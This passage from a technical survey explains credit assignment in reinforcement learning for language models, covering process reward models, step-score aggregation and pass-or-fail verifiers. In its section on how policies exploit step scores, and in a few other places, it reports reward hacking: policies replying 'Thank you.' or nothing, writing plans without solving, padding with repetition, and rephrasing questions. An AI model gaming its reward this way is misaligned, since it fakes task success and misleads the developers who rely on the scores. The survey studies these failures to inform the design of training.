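*TCPO* (August 2026) addresses a further problem with using a model's verdicts, which is that the score for a turn still has to be converted into credit. Suppose a judge marks C's steps 1, 0 and 1 for correctness. Used directly as advantages, the marks add up to +2 even though the answer failed. Subtracting their mean gives +0.33, −0.67 and +0.33. Only the incorrect step now has a negative advantage, but the total is zero whether the answer passes or fails. The conversion has to set both the scale of the scores and their relation to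 the final reward.

### What a log of text can establish

Zhang states precisely when a comparison of this kind measures an effect. Call the choice in question $u$, which may be a token, a step or a whole turn. The policy chose $a$, and a stated rule $q$ supplies the alternative $a'$. The effect is

$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \,\big|\, \text{same state before } u\big],$$

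the difference in reward between carrying on after $a$ and carrying on after $a'$. It depends on the alternative. If the policy itself draws $a'$, the effect of C's false product is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, its advantage. If $a'$ is always the correct product, the effect is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Both numbers are right, for different questions. The policy that writes the continuation, the judge and the cut-off length are also part of the definition.

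Zhang's first proposition is that restoring the exact state identifies this effect. If both branches start from the same state and use the same rules for continuing and scoring, the average difference in their rewards is an unbiased estimate of it. Giving the branches the same random numbers can change the noise but not the quantity being estimated.

The second proposition says that without restoring the state or making further assumptions, a log of text, actions and rewards may not reveal even whether an action helped or harmed. The proof constructs two worlds. In both, the agent always sees the same text, and a hidden fair coin $Z$ lands on 0 or 1. The agent's action always equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1. The worlds differ only in what the other action would have earned:

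| Coin | Action taken | Reward received | Other action's reward, world 1 | Other action's reward, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, choosing action 1 over action 0 gains 1 when the coin shows 1 and nothing when it shows 0, an average effect of +1/2. In world 2, the same choice gains nothing when the coin shows 1 and loses 1 when it shows 0, an average effect of −1/2. The logs are identical, so no method that uses only the logs can tell the worlds apart, however much data it has.

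The example works only if the action depends on the coin, even though the text doesn't mention the coin. This can't happen in ordinary training, because the program draws each token at random from probabilities that depend only on the policy's input. Given that complete input, the choice is independent of anything hidden, much as in a randomised trial. The policy gradient from the first sections therefore remains valid. The problem arises when the log leaves out part of the input, such as retrieved documents or a memory file, when the attempts come from people or other systems, or when a method groups attempts by the current page and ignores how they got there. In these cases, Zhang requires that the recorded state include whatever influences both the action and the outcome, and that each action have some chance of being taken.

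Applied to the methods in this section, the distinction gives the following division:

| Method | Source of credit | Measures or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO, SPO | New continuations from the same prefix | Measures, if the text is the whole state |
| TEMPO | Logged answers with the same prefix | Measures, often from a single outcome |
| GiGPO | Logged attempts that visited the same state | Measures only if the match covers all relevant history |
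| Turn-PPO | A critic's estimate for each turn | Predicts |
| HCAPO | A model's judgement after the outcome | Predicts |
| TCPO | Scores converted into credit | Predicts, if a model supplies the scores |

Training on predictions can still produce a good policy, as it did with the repaired critics on long solutions, where measuring every step would have taken too much compute. A developer of agents could check such predictions against real continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for the critic. The developer could do this for a small sample of turns, using a copy of the environment that allows restarts.

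## Reward models that score each step

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of a solution. Developers first label the steps of many solutions and train the network to predict the labels. During reinforcement learning, it scores the steps of each new rollout without generating any continuations. The scores are predictions of the labels, so their meaning depends on how the developers obtained the labels.

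### Where the labels come from

The first labels came from people. As Wang, Li and colleagues recount in *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to judge individual steps of mathematical solutions. Lightman's team sorted steps into good, neutral and bad. With two classes, the usual loss is

$$-\sum_k \big[\, c_k \log p_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big],$$

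where $c_k$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $p_k$ is the network's predicted probability that step $k$ is good.

Uesato's team found that step labels and outcome labels gave similar results on grade-school problems. On competition problems, Lightman's team found a clear advantage for step labels, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates at about 8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that grade-school solutions have too few steps for the difference to matter. Lightman's team used the reward model to pick the best of many finished answers. Training a policy on the same scores is a harder test of the model, because the policy can learn to produce answers that the model scores too highly.

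Human labels for difficult mathematics are expensive, so Wang and colleagues labelled steps automatically. A language model with 7 billion parameters completed each solution eight times from the end of each step. The *soft* label for a step is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and the *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained the reward model on the hard labels, which were easier to use with standard language-model software.

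Hard labels can count a wrong step as good, because one correct completion is enough. Suppose the completing model has the same chances of success as the policy in the running example. From answer C's false product, 17 × 4 = 58, each completion has a 0.1 chance of reaching the right answer, so the chance that at least one of eight does is $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$, and the false product is labeled good more often than not. A stronger completing model would correct the mistake more often, so the step would be labeled good even more often.

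*AutoPSV* (2024) also starts from final answers but does not require sampling continuations. It trains a network on outcomes to estimate the chance of success from any partial solution, then uses large drops in that estimate to locate the first error.

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained scorer with a general-purpose language model of 70 or 72 billion parameters, which reads a whole answer and lists the wrong steps in one pass. Because a single critique can be mistaken, the method generates several and takes a vote. Suppose each of four critiques catches a real error 80% of the time and wrongly flags a good step 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring all four to agree catches 41% of errors and flags 0.2% of good steps, while requiring at least two to agree catches 97% and flags 18%. Critiques from the same model probably share some mistakes,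 so voting will help less than this in practice.

### Correctness, promise and progress

These labels measure different things. A step score can say whether the step is correct, how promising the prefix is once the step is written, or how much progress the step made, meaning the change in the chance of success. Answer C separates the three:

| Step of answer C | Correctness | Promise | Progress |
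|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The addition in the last step is correct, but the solution has no chance of success after it. Human marks and the critiques in *CAPO* measure whether a step is correct. Soft labels from continuations measure a step's promise, which is the chance of success after it. The differences that VinePPO computes during training measure progress, which is how much the step changes that chance.

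A step can also be correct but make no progress. Restating the question, for example, has a promise of 0.5, the same as the value of the prompt. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that correctness is the wrong target for training, since a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer. They also object that promise combines the merit of a step with that of everything before it. In their example, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 ranks above one that raises it by 0.20, because the harmful step follows a better prefix.

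### From step scores to advantages

The training program usually assigns each step's score to the step's last token and then credits every token with the sum of the rewards from that point on. For C, the sums before subtracting a baseline are:

| Score used as the reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Progress | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

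Progress summed from one step to the end equals the final reward minus the value just before that step. This is the credit PPO assigns at $\lambda = 1$ with an exact critic, and it differs from the outcome reward only by a baseline.

Summing promise over steps is riskier because it rewards length. A policy that has reached a prefix with a 0.9 chance of success can restate its last result and collect another 0.9 each time. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that this reward can change which policy is best, by constructing a task in which the policy that maximises summed promise falls short of the best possible reward by at least 1/3. Summing progress, measured under any fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping.

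In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues nevertheless improved on outcome rewards by giving PPO a score after each step. For Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was:

| Training | GSM8K (grade-school) | MATH (competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with a score for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

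The comparison is with a learned outcome model, so it does not show that step scores beat an answer matcher. The models also handled at most 512 tokens, which limited how much reward they could collect by adding steps.

*CAPO* credits a step's tokens only with that step's own mark and the verdict on the whole answer. The reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = C\,R - P\,\mathbf{1}[t \text{ is in a flagged step}],$$

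where $R$ is the verifier's 1 or 0, $C$ sets the weight of the outcome and $P$ the penalty for an error. The program then subtracts the mean over all tokens in the group of answers and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose $C = 2$, $P = 1$, all steps are equally long, and the critique flags only the false product in answer C and the false sum in answer D. Every step of A and B then gets an advantage of +0.96. In C and D, the flagged steps get −1.51 and the others −0.69. C's correct first step still gets negative credit, but this step's credit sums to +0.55 across the four answers, whereas under GRPO it sums to zero.

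*CAPO* raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks to 34.8%, versus 31.2% for GRPO. GRPO with a language model judging only whole answers scored 31.1%, so a large judge alone does not explain the gain. But Qwen2.5-7B had scored 31.3% before any reinforcement learning, so GRPO did not improve it here and was a weak baseline. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, *CAPO* scored 23.7% using a majority vote and 20.6% using a single critique, while GRPO scored 21.6%.

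### Summing or taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for most failures of process rewards in training. Developers who use step scores to choose among finished answers typically judge each answer by its lowest score, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Training on the sum pursues a different goal. Their method, PURE, therefore credits each step with the lowest score still to come. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps and $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, the credit before subtracting a baseline is

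$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a process reward model gives C's steps scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8:

| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 1 after adding two harmless steps scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Padding doubles the sum but leaves the minimum unchanged. However, the minimum does not distinguish the worst step from the correct steps before it, so C's correct first product gets the same 0.1 as the false one.

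PURE needs little new code. It multiplies each score by a softmax weight that favours low scores,

$$r_k^* = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_k,$$

and then sums as usual. With the temperature $T = 0.1$ that Cheng and colleagues used, the credits in the example are 0.101, 0.101 and 0.001.

Researchers trained a process reward model on Lightman's human labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. When credit was the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The policy had learned to write plans without solving the problem, because planning steps scored higher than solution steps. When credit was the minimum step reward, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy as training with a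 verifier alone in about 30% of the training steps.

The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks. In the mixed runs, the program had stored answers for only a tenth of the problems:

| Base model | Untrained | Verifier only | Step scores only | Step scores and some verifier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
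| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone do about as well as the verifier, and combining the two does better with all three models. The largest gain, 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because one contest, AMC 2023, accounts for 4.5 of those points and the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but spread over four of the five benchmarks.

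### Progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add a reward for progress. Measuring progress under the policy in training would be pointless, because the outcome gradient already contains it. They measure it under another policy, the *prover*: a step earns credit if it raises the prover's chance of finishing the answer correctly. With $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\mu$ for the prover, the gradient is

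$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\,\big(Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big],$$

where $a_h$ is step $h$, $s_h$ is the prefix before it and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If the prover is the policy itself, this is just the ordinary outcome gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If the program also added the progress of later steps, the sum would telescope into the final reward minus a baseline, and the prover would drop out of the expected gradient. Leaving out later progress lets a useful step earn credit even in an answer that fails. It also removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so the choice of prover matters.

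One candidate is a prover that samples $K$ continuations from the policy and keeps a correct one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Its progress scores for answer C are:

| Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Best of 4 | +0.04 | −0.63 | −0.34 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

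The best-of-32 prover recovers from the false product 97% of the time, so it hardly penalises that step and instead penalises the correct addition that ends the answer. A moderately strong prover is more useful on problems that the policy rarely solves. A step that raises the policy's chance from 2% to 5% raises the best-of-4 prover's chance from 8% to 19%, which is much easier to detect. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for an idealised update, the guaranteed improvement grows with how strongly the prover distinguishes between the policy's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover's ranking of them conflicts with the policy's own advantages.

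A network trained to predict the prover's progress removed the need to run the prover during training. When few samples were available for the network's training data, covering many solutions with few continuations each worked better. With more samples, using more continuations per prefix worked better because it reduced the noise in the labels.

They tested this on competition problems with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. With progress rewards added, the models were more than 7% more accurate than with an outcome reward model alone (the paper's abstract says more than 6%), and they reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which both policies soon surpassed. A prover can therefore help a policy stronger than itself, unlike a teacher whose answers the policy imitates. When they instead rewarded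 promise under a strong prover, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing earned a high reward because a strong prover can succeed from it as easily as from the original question.

### Learning step rewards from outcomes during training

A step scorer that stays fixed becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. PRIME, short for process reinforcement through implicit rewards, keeps updating the scorer during training and needs only outcome labels to do so. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which uses a language model $\pi_\phi$ as the scorer and defines the reward for a token as a log-ratio, as in DPO:

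$$r_{\phi,t} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The sum over an answer, $r_\phi(y)$, serves as a prediction of the verdict $R$. The scorer minimises

$$-R \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big),$$

which raises the total for answers that pass and lowers it for answers that fail.

In each round, the policy writes several answers per prompt, the verifier checks them, and the program updates the scorer on the verdicts. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes, PRIME then adds the token rewards to the outcome reward, each with a leave-one-out baseline:

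$$\hat A_{i,t} = \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j\Big) + \Big(\sum_{k\ge t} r_{\phi,k}^{(i)} - b_i\Big).$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers and $b_i$ is a baseline computed from the token rewards of the other answers.

A scorer trained on verdicts about whole answers can learn about individual steps, because the effects of right and wrong answers largely cancel on the steps they share. GRPO learns from uniform credit in the same way. In the running example, the loss lowers the reward for the false product 58, while the increases and decreases in the reward for the shared product 340 largely cancel. Unlike GRPO's credit, the scorer can apply what it has learned to new answers. As with DPO, how the reward is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises.

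There is little evidence that PRIME's token rewards improve training. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a public PRIME model averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks, against 48.3% for their own verifier-only run from the same base model. The two runs used different training recipes, so the 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that the token rewards helped. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* provides better evidence about the scorer. Its models were trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding step labels did not make them better at choosing among finished answers.

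PRIME's loss requires a pass-or-fail label. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this requirement for agents by training the scorer on pairs of attempts with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reference model is the policy from the previous update.

### How policies exploit step scores

Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. They also cite the report on the risk that a policy will exploit rewards from a neural network. Xie and colleagues object that good labels are costly and that a conventional process reward model must run several times per answer.

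In PURE's experiments, taking the minimum step score delayed exploitation of the process reward model but did not prevent it. In runs with step scores alone, the reward from this model kept rising after training step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you." or with nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a line cannot take into account that no solution follows. Taking the minimum may even encourage these replies, since an answer that attempts nothing difficult contains no low-scoring step.

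The choice of baseline created another loophole. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other answers' average score at every step, answers with more steps had more subtracted in total, so the policy began writing its whole solution as a single step. A token-level baseline avoided this.

Using verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems stopped the empty replies. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365, within five gradient steps of the first warning signs. The policy had begun producing long, repetitive answers that still ended in the right number. The verifier passed them, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition. Detecting repetition with a simple rule did not help much, because the policy began repeating itself in ways the rule missed.

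Accurate step scores can also mislead a policy if they carry too much weight. Xie and colleagues found that a large penalty for wrong steps led to longer answers full of simple, correct steps and to fewer correct final answers. With $C = 2$, average accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks was 29.3% for a penalty of 0.1, 30.2% for 1, 29.5% for 2 and 26.2% for 5. The differences among the smaller penalties may be noise, but a penalty of 5 clearly lowered accuracy. At that setting, a wrong step in a correct answer earns −3, less than a correct step in a wrong answer.

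*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer kind of reward model, one trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to instruct the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing critiques.

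*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. In its experiment on a problem whose answer is 117, the right answer always earns 1, and 118, a known near miss, earns 0.6. Any other answer earns its step scores, minus 0.3 if the judge finds that the reasoning loops. These rules limit what a policy can gain from steps alone, but a developer must know the likely near misses and loops in advance.

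*Reward Under Attack* (2026) observes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of process reward models much less than those of outcome reward models. Their accuracy leaves room for such weaknesses. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained had the best average score at the time on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, and that score was 57.5 out of 100. (The score, F1, combines two kinds of accuracy.)

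### Outcome labels against step labels in theory

If a policy can exploit step scores and good labels are expensive, it matters how much information the labels add. Jia and colleagues argue that they add little. They compare two sets of logged attempts. In one, every step $h$ has its own reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. In the other, only the total over the $H$ steps is known. From the totals, a learner can fit a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each step, by minimising

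$$\sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt and $R$ its total. The learner then trains on $\hat r$ as if it consisted of real step labels.

The proof shows that totals expose errors in the step rewards if different attempts pass through the same states, even though a reward that is too high at one step and too low at another can give the right total for a single attempt. Suppose $\hat r$ is 0.3 too high on one route to a state, 0.3 too low on another, and 0.3 too low on the continuation from there. The errors cancel for an attempt that takes the first route, but the total for one that takes the second is 0.6 too low.

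With $n$ logged attempts, the error in the estimated reward of a policy $\pi$ is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{off}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage, where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $d_h^{\text{off}}(s,a)$ is how often the policy that produced the log does. The attempts must be independent and come from one fixed policy. Under these conditions, outcome labels are as good as step labels up to a power of $H$.

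The coverage condition weakens the result for language models. Suppose a solution consists of ten choices between two options, the log comes from random choices, and $\pi$ always chooses correctly. If the state were only the number of the current step, the log would contain each correct choice half the time, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ would be 2. In text, however, the state is the whole prefix. Only one random attempt in 1,024 gets all ten choices right, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 1,024, and it doubles with every further choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token text their coefficient essentially reduces to coverage of whole answers. Step labels do not fix poor coverage either, so in this case the theorem gives no useful guarantee for comparing them with outcome labels.

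The number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps and a trillion for 10,000 tokens. The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Human marks for correctness don't meet this assumption, because they can penalise a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. No amount of outcome data contains that information.

Finally, the theorem covers only logged data. Jia and colleagues leave training on fresh attempts to future work, but the arguments for step labels are strongest there. Earlier feedback can shorten the search, as Zhong and colleagues argued for token rewards. If only one sequence of the ten binary choices passes, seeing the first wrong step of each failure reduces the maximum number of attempts needed from 1,024 to 11. Setlur and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained a policy to produce a hidden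 sequence of tokens. Outcome rewards alone were ineffective, but adding progress rewards brought the policy to 100% success in 350 iterations. Provers that were too weak or too strong did not help.

These results are compatible with the theorem. If the policy already solves a problem fairly often, verdicts on whole answers contain enough information to work out which steps matter. If it almost never solves the problem, nearly all the verdicts are failures, and a reliable step score can direct the search.

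Labelling effort also matters when comparing step labels with outcome labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines the value of step labels for a fixed number of training examples. In its example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance, labelling one case step by step takes 12 legal judgements, whereas an outcome label takes one. A fair comparison would therefore give the outcome-trained model up to 12 times as many cases.

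## Pass-or-fail verifiers as the source of reward

A verifier checks finished answers, and the training program derives all credit from the pass-or-fail results. The developer supplies the verifier but no step labels or preference data.

### The path of a verdict

When the policy finishes answer A to 17 × 24, the program must first find the final answer in the text. Developers usually instruct the policy to put it in a marked box, and an extraction rule copies the box's contents. If the policy writes 408 outside the box, the rule finds nothing and the answer fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that extraction alone can shift accuracy on the MATH competition problems by up to 10 points.

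The checker then compares the extracted text with a stored answer. A checker that compares characters wrongly rejects "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". *DAPO* (2025), which describes the critic-free training system mentioned earlier, avoids most such cases by rewriting the problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the rewritten problem is $a+b+c$.

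For code, the checker runs the program on tests. A faulty program may never stop, so the checker needs a time limit. Any program that exceeds the limit fails, even if it is correct.

Answers also have a length limit, which is 20,480 tokens in *DAPO*. An answer that reaches the limit is often incomplete, but failing all such answers penalises sound reasoning for its length. When training left them out of the loss instead, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 30% to 36%. The full system also subtracts a length penalty from the reward. The penalty grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

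The verdict then becomes a number. *DAPO* uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but GRPO's normalisation gives the same advantages either way. From this point on, the training program does the same thing with a verdict as with a reward model's score:

| Link in the chain | Reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | Comparisons between answers | Stored answers, tests or formal statements |
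| Reward for an answer | A graded score with an arbitrary zero | Pass or fail |
| Equal rewards within a group | Rare | Common |
| Advantage, clipping and weight update | The same | The same |

### Groups without contrast

The policy gradient doesn't require differentiating the verifier. But if all the answers in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient.

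If each of $G$ independent answers passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight answers contribute nothing, because all eight fail and get the same reward. A pass rate of 99% gives the same chance of a group contributing nothing as 1% does, and 90% gives the same chance as 10%. A reward model would still rank eight wrong answers, though the ranking might be mostly noise.

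The expected gradient is nonzero, but it comes entirely from the few groups that contain both passing and failing answers, and a batch may have too few of these for a reliable update. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. In *DAPO*, the share of prompts for which every sampled answer was correct kept rising during training.

Mixed groups also distort the estimate of a prompt's difficulty. A mixed group of eight has a pass rate of at least 1/8, so if the true rate is 1%, a right answer gets an advantage of at most 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 before scaling, instead of 0.99. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that finds that, in general, group averages understate the advantage on hard prompts and overstate it on easy ones.

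### Finding or replacing the missing contrast

*DAPO* handles uniform groups with *dynamic sampling*, which discards every prompt whose answers all passed or all failed and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding it as the last of several changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of them. The gain from each change depends on the order in which they were added, so the eight points do not measure what dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO.

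The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so the filter doesn't change the direction of the expected update, apart from details of how the loss averages over tokens. It makes the gradient less noisy because every group in the batch now contributes to it.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) criticises the filter for amplifying the advantages of wrong answers more than those of right ones when a prompt is hard. At a pass rate of 1% with groups of eight, a right answer is almost always in a mixed group, so filtering hardly changes the average advantage of right answers. A wrong answer is in a mixed group only when at least one of the other seven answers passes, which happens 6.8% of the time, so filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers by about 15. But this average grows in magnitude only because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage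 was zero, and the positive and negative advantages still cancel exactly within every group that remains.

Cost is a stronger objection. To get one mixed group of 16 at a pass rate of 1%, the program needs 6.7 groups on average, or about 108 answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the cost of a slightly different procedure, which keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a pass and a failure. The expected number of answers is

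$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1,$$

which is 3 at a pass rate of 50% and 100 at 1%. It also points out that published results usually count learning steps, and that each of these may take several sampling steps, for example five. *DAPO* replies in advance that a few very long answers take up most of the generation time, so extra prompts need not slow training much. In its own test, dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner.

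In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), by contrast, training with dynamic sampling stopped improving after about 75 steps, while training without it continued to improve. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But *DAPO*'s filter keeps or discards all the answers to a prompt together, so either this explanation is mistaken or the experiment tested a different filter.

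A *curriculum* avoids some of the waste by choosing prompts before sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives less priority to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. It also samples only one answer per prompt, so it uses an estimate of the prompt's pass rate as the baseline instead of a group average. With a baseline of 0.01, a failure gets an advantage of −0.01 and a success gets +0.99. Without groups, the training signal can't vanish because every answer in a group got the same reward, but the many failures still provide very little signal. The estimated pass rates also go out of date as the policy changes, so a curriculum has to keep retesting prompts it has set aside.

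Larger groups can yield fewer mixed groups from the same number of answers. At a pass rate of 1%, sampling 64 answers to a prompt instead of 8 raises the chance of a mixed group from 0.077 to 0.474, but spreading those 64 answers over eight equally hard prompts gives 0.62 mixed groups on average. Larger groups therefore do not reduce the number of answers needed to find a success, although they make each baseline more precise. Models trained with larger groups did learn faster in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, but on grade-school problems, where successes are much more common.

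If every answer fails, the program can also add a correct answer from elsewhere. AR3PO, the method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), samples answers in stages and stops once one is correct. If none is, it replaces one of the failures with an earlier correct answer to the same prompt. The group then has both correct and incorrect answers to compare, but this works only for prompts that the policy has solved before, and the reused answer comes from an older policy. The stopping rule also makes the group's pass rate a biased estimate, for the same reason as when a program resamples a prefix until one continuation passes.

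Dynamic sampling and curricula shift computation to prompts of medium difficulty, whereas larger groups and reused answers are meant to help the model learn from hard ones. Among the results covered here, only dynamic sampling has a measured gain on a large model, and that gain comes from a single series of runs.

### How much information a verdict carries

Uniform groups are an extreme case of a general limit. The average information in a verdict, in bits, is at most

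$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Eight verdicts on a prompt with a 1% pass rate therefore carry at most 0.65 bits in total. No method of dividing credit among tokens can add to the information about correctness in the verdicts. A critic can only combine that information with what it learned from other prompts.

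*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) uses this limit to explain why small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, leaves the model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices. Training changes only the thinner matrices. Policy-gradient training gives the model about one bit of information per answer, whereas supervised training gives it information with every token, so in reinforcement learning an adapter with a few million parameters should have room for everything the model learns.

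A low-rank adapter plausibly has enough parameters to store the information in pass-or-fail verdicts. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, which gives 8,192 verdicts per batch. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so a thousand such batches would contain at most 8.2 million bits. Akgül and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, which had between 0.27% and 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, even the lower figure is about 19 million parameters.

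On GSM8K and a set of MATH problems, their adapters were as accurate as models trained with full reinforcement learning. However, they trained the adapters to copy those models' token probabilities on 100 problems. This shows that a small adapter can hold the change made by reinforcement learning, but not that it could have learned the change from a verifier's verdicts. For that, they cite separate work in which reinforcement learning restricted to an adapter matched training all the weights.

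The number of bits in the verifier's rewards limits what the policy can learn about correctness, but it does not prove on its own that an adapter will suffice. The number of weights that must change depends on how the model stores the behaviour. In principle, a single bit could select between two behaviours that differ in every weight.

### Random errors in the verdict

So far, every verdict has been right. Suppose instead that the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, at random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how this changes the expected reward. With $\rho_0$ for the rate of false passes, $\rho_1$ for the rate of false fails and $R^*$ for the true reward, it is

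$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* = 0.05 + 0.75\,R^*.$$

The baseline removes the 0.05, so the expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 75% of its size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor slightly. At a true pass rate of 50%, right and wrong answers get average advantages of about +0.76 and −0.76 in a large group, instead of +1 and −1.

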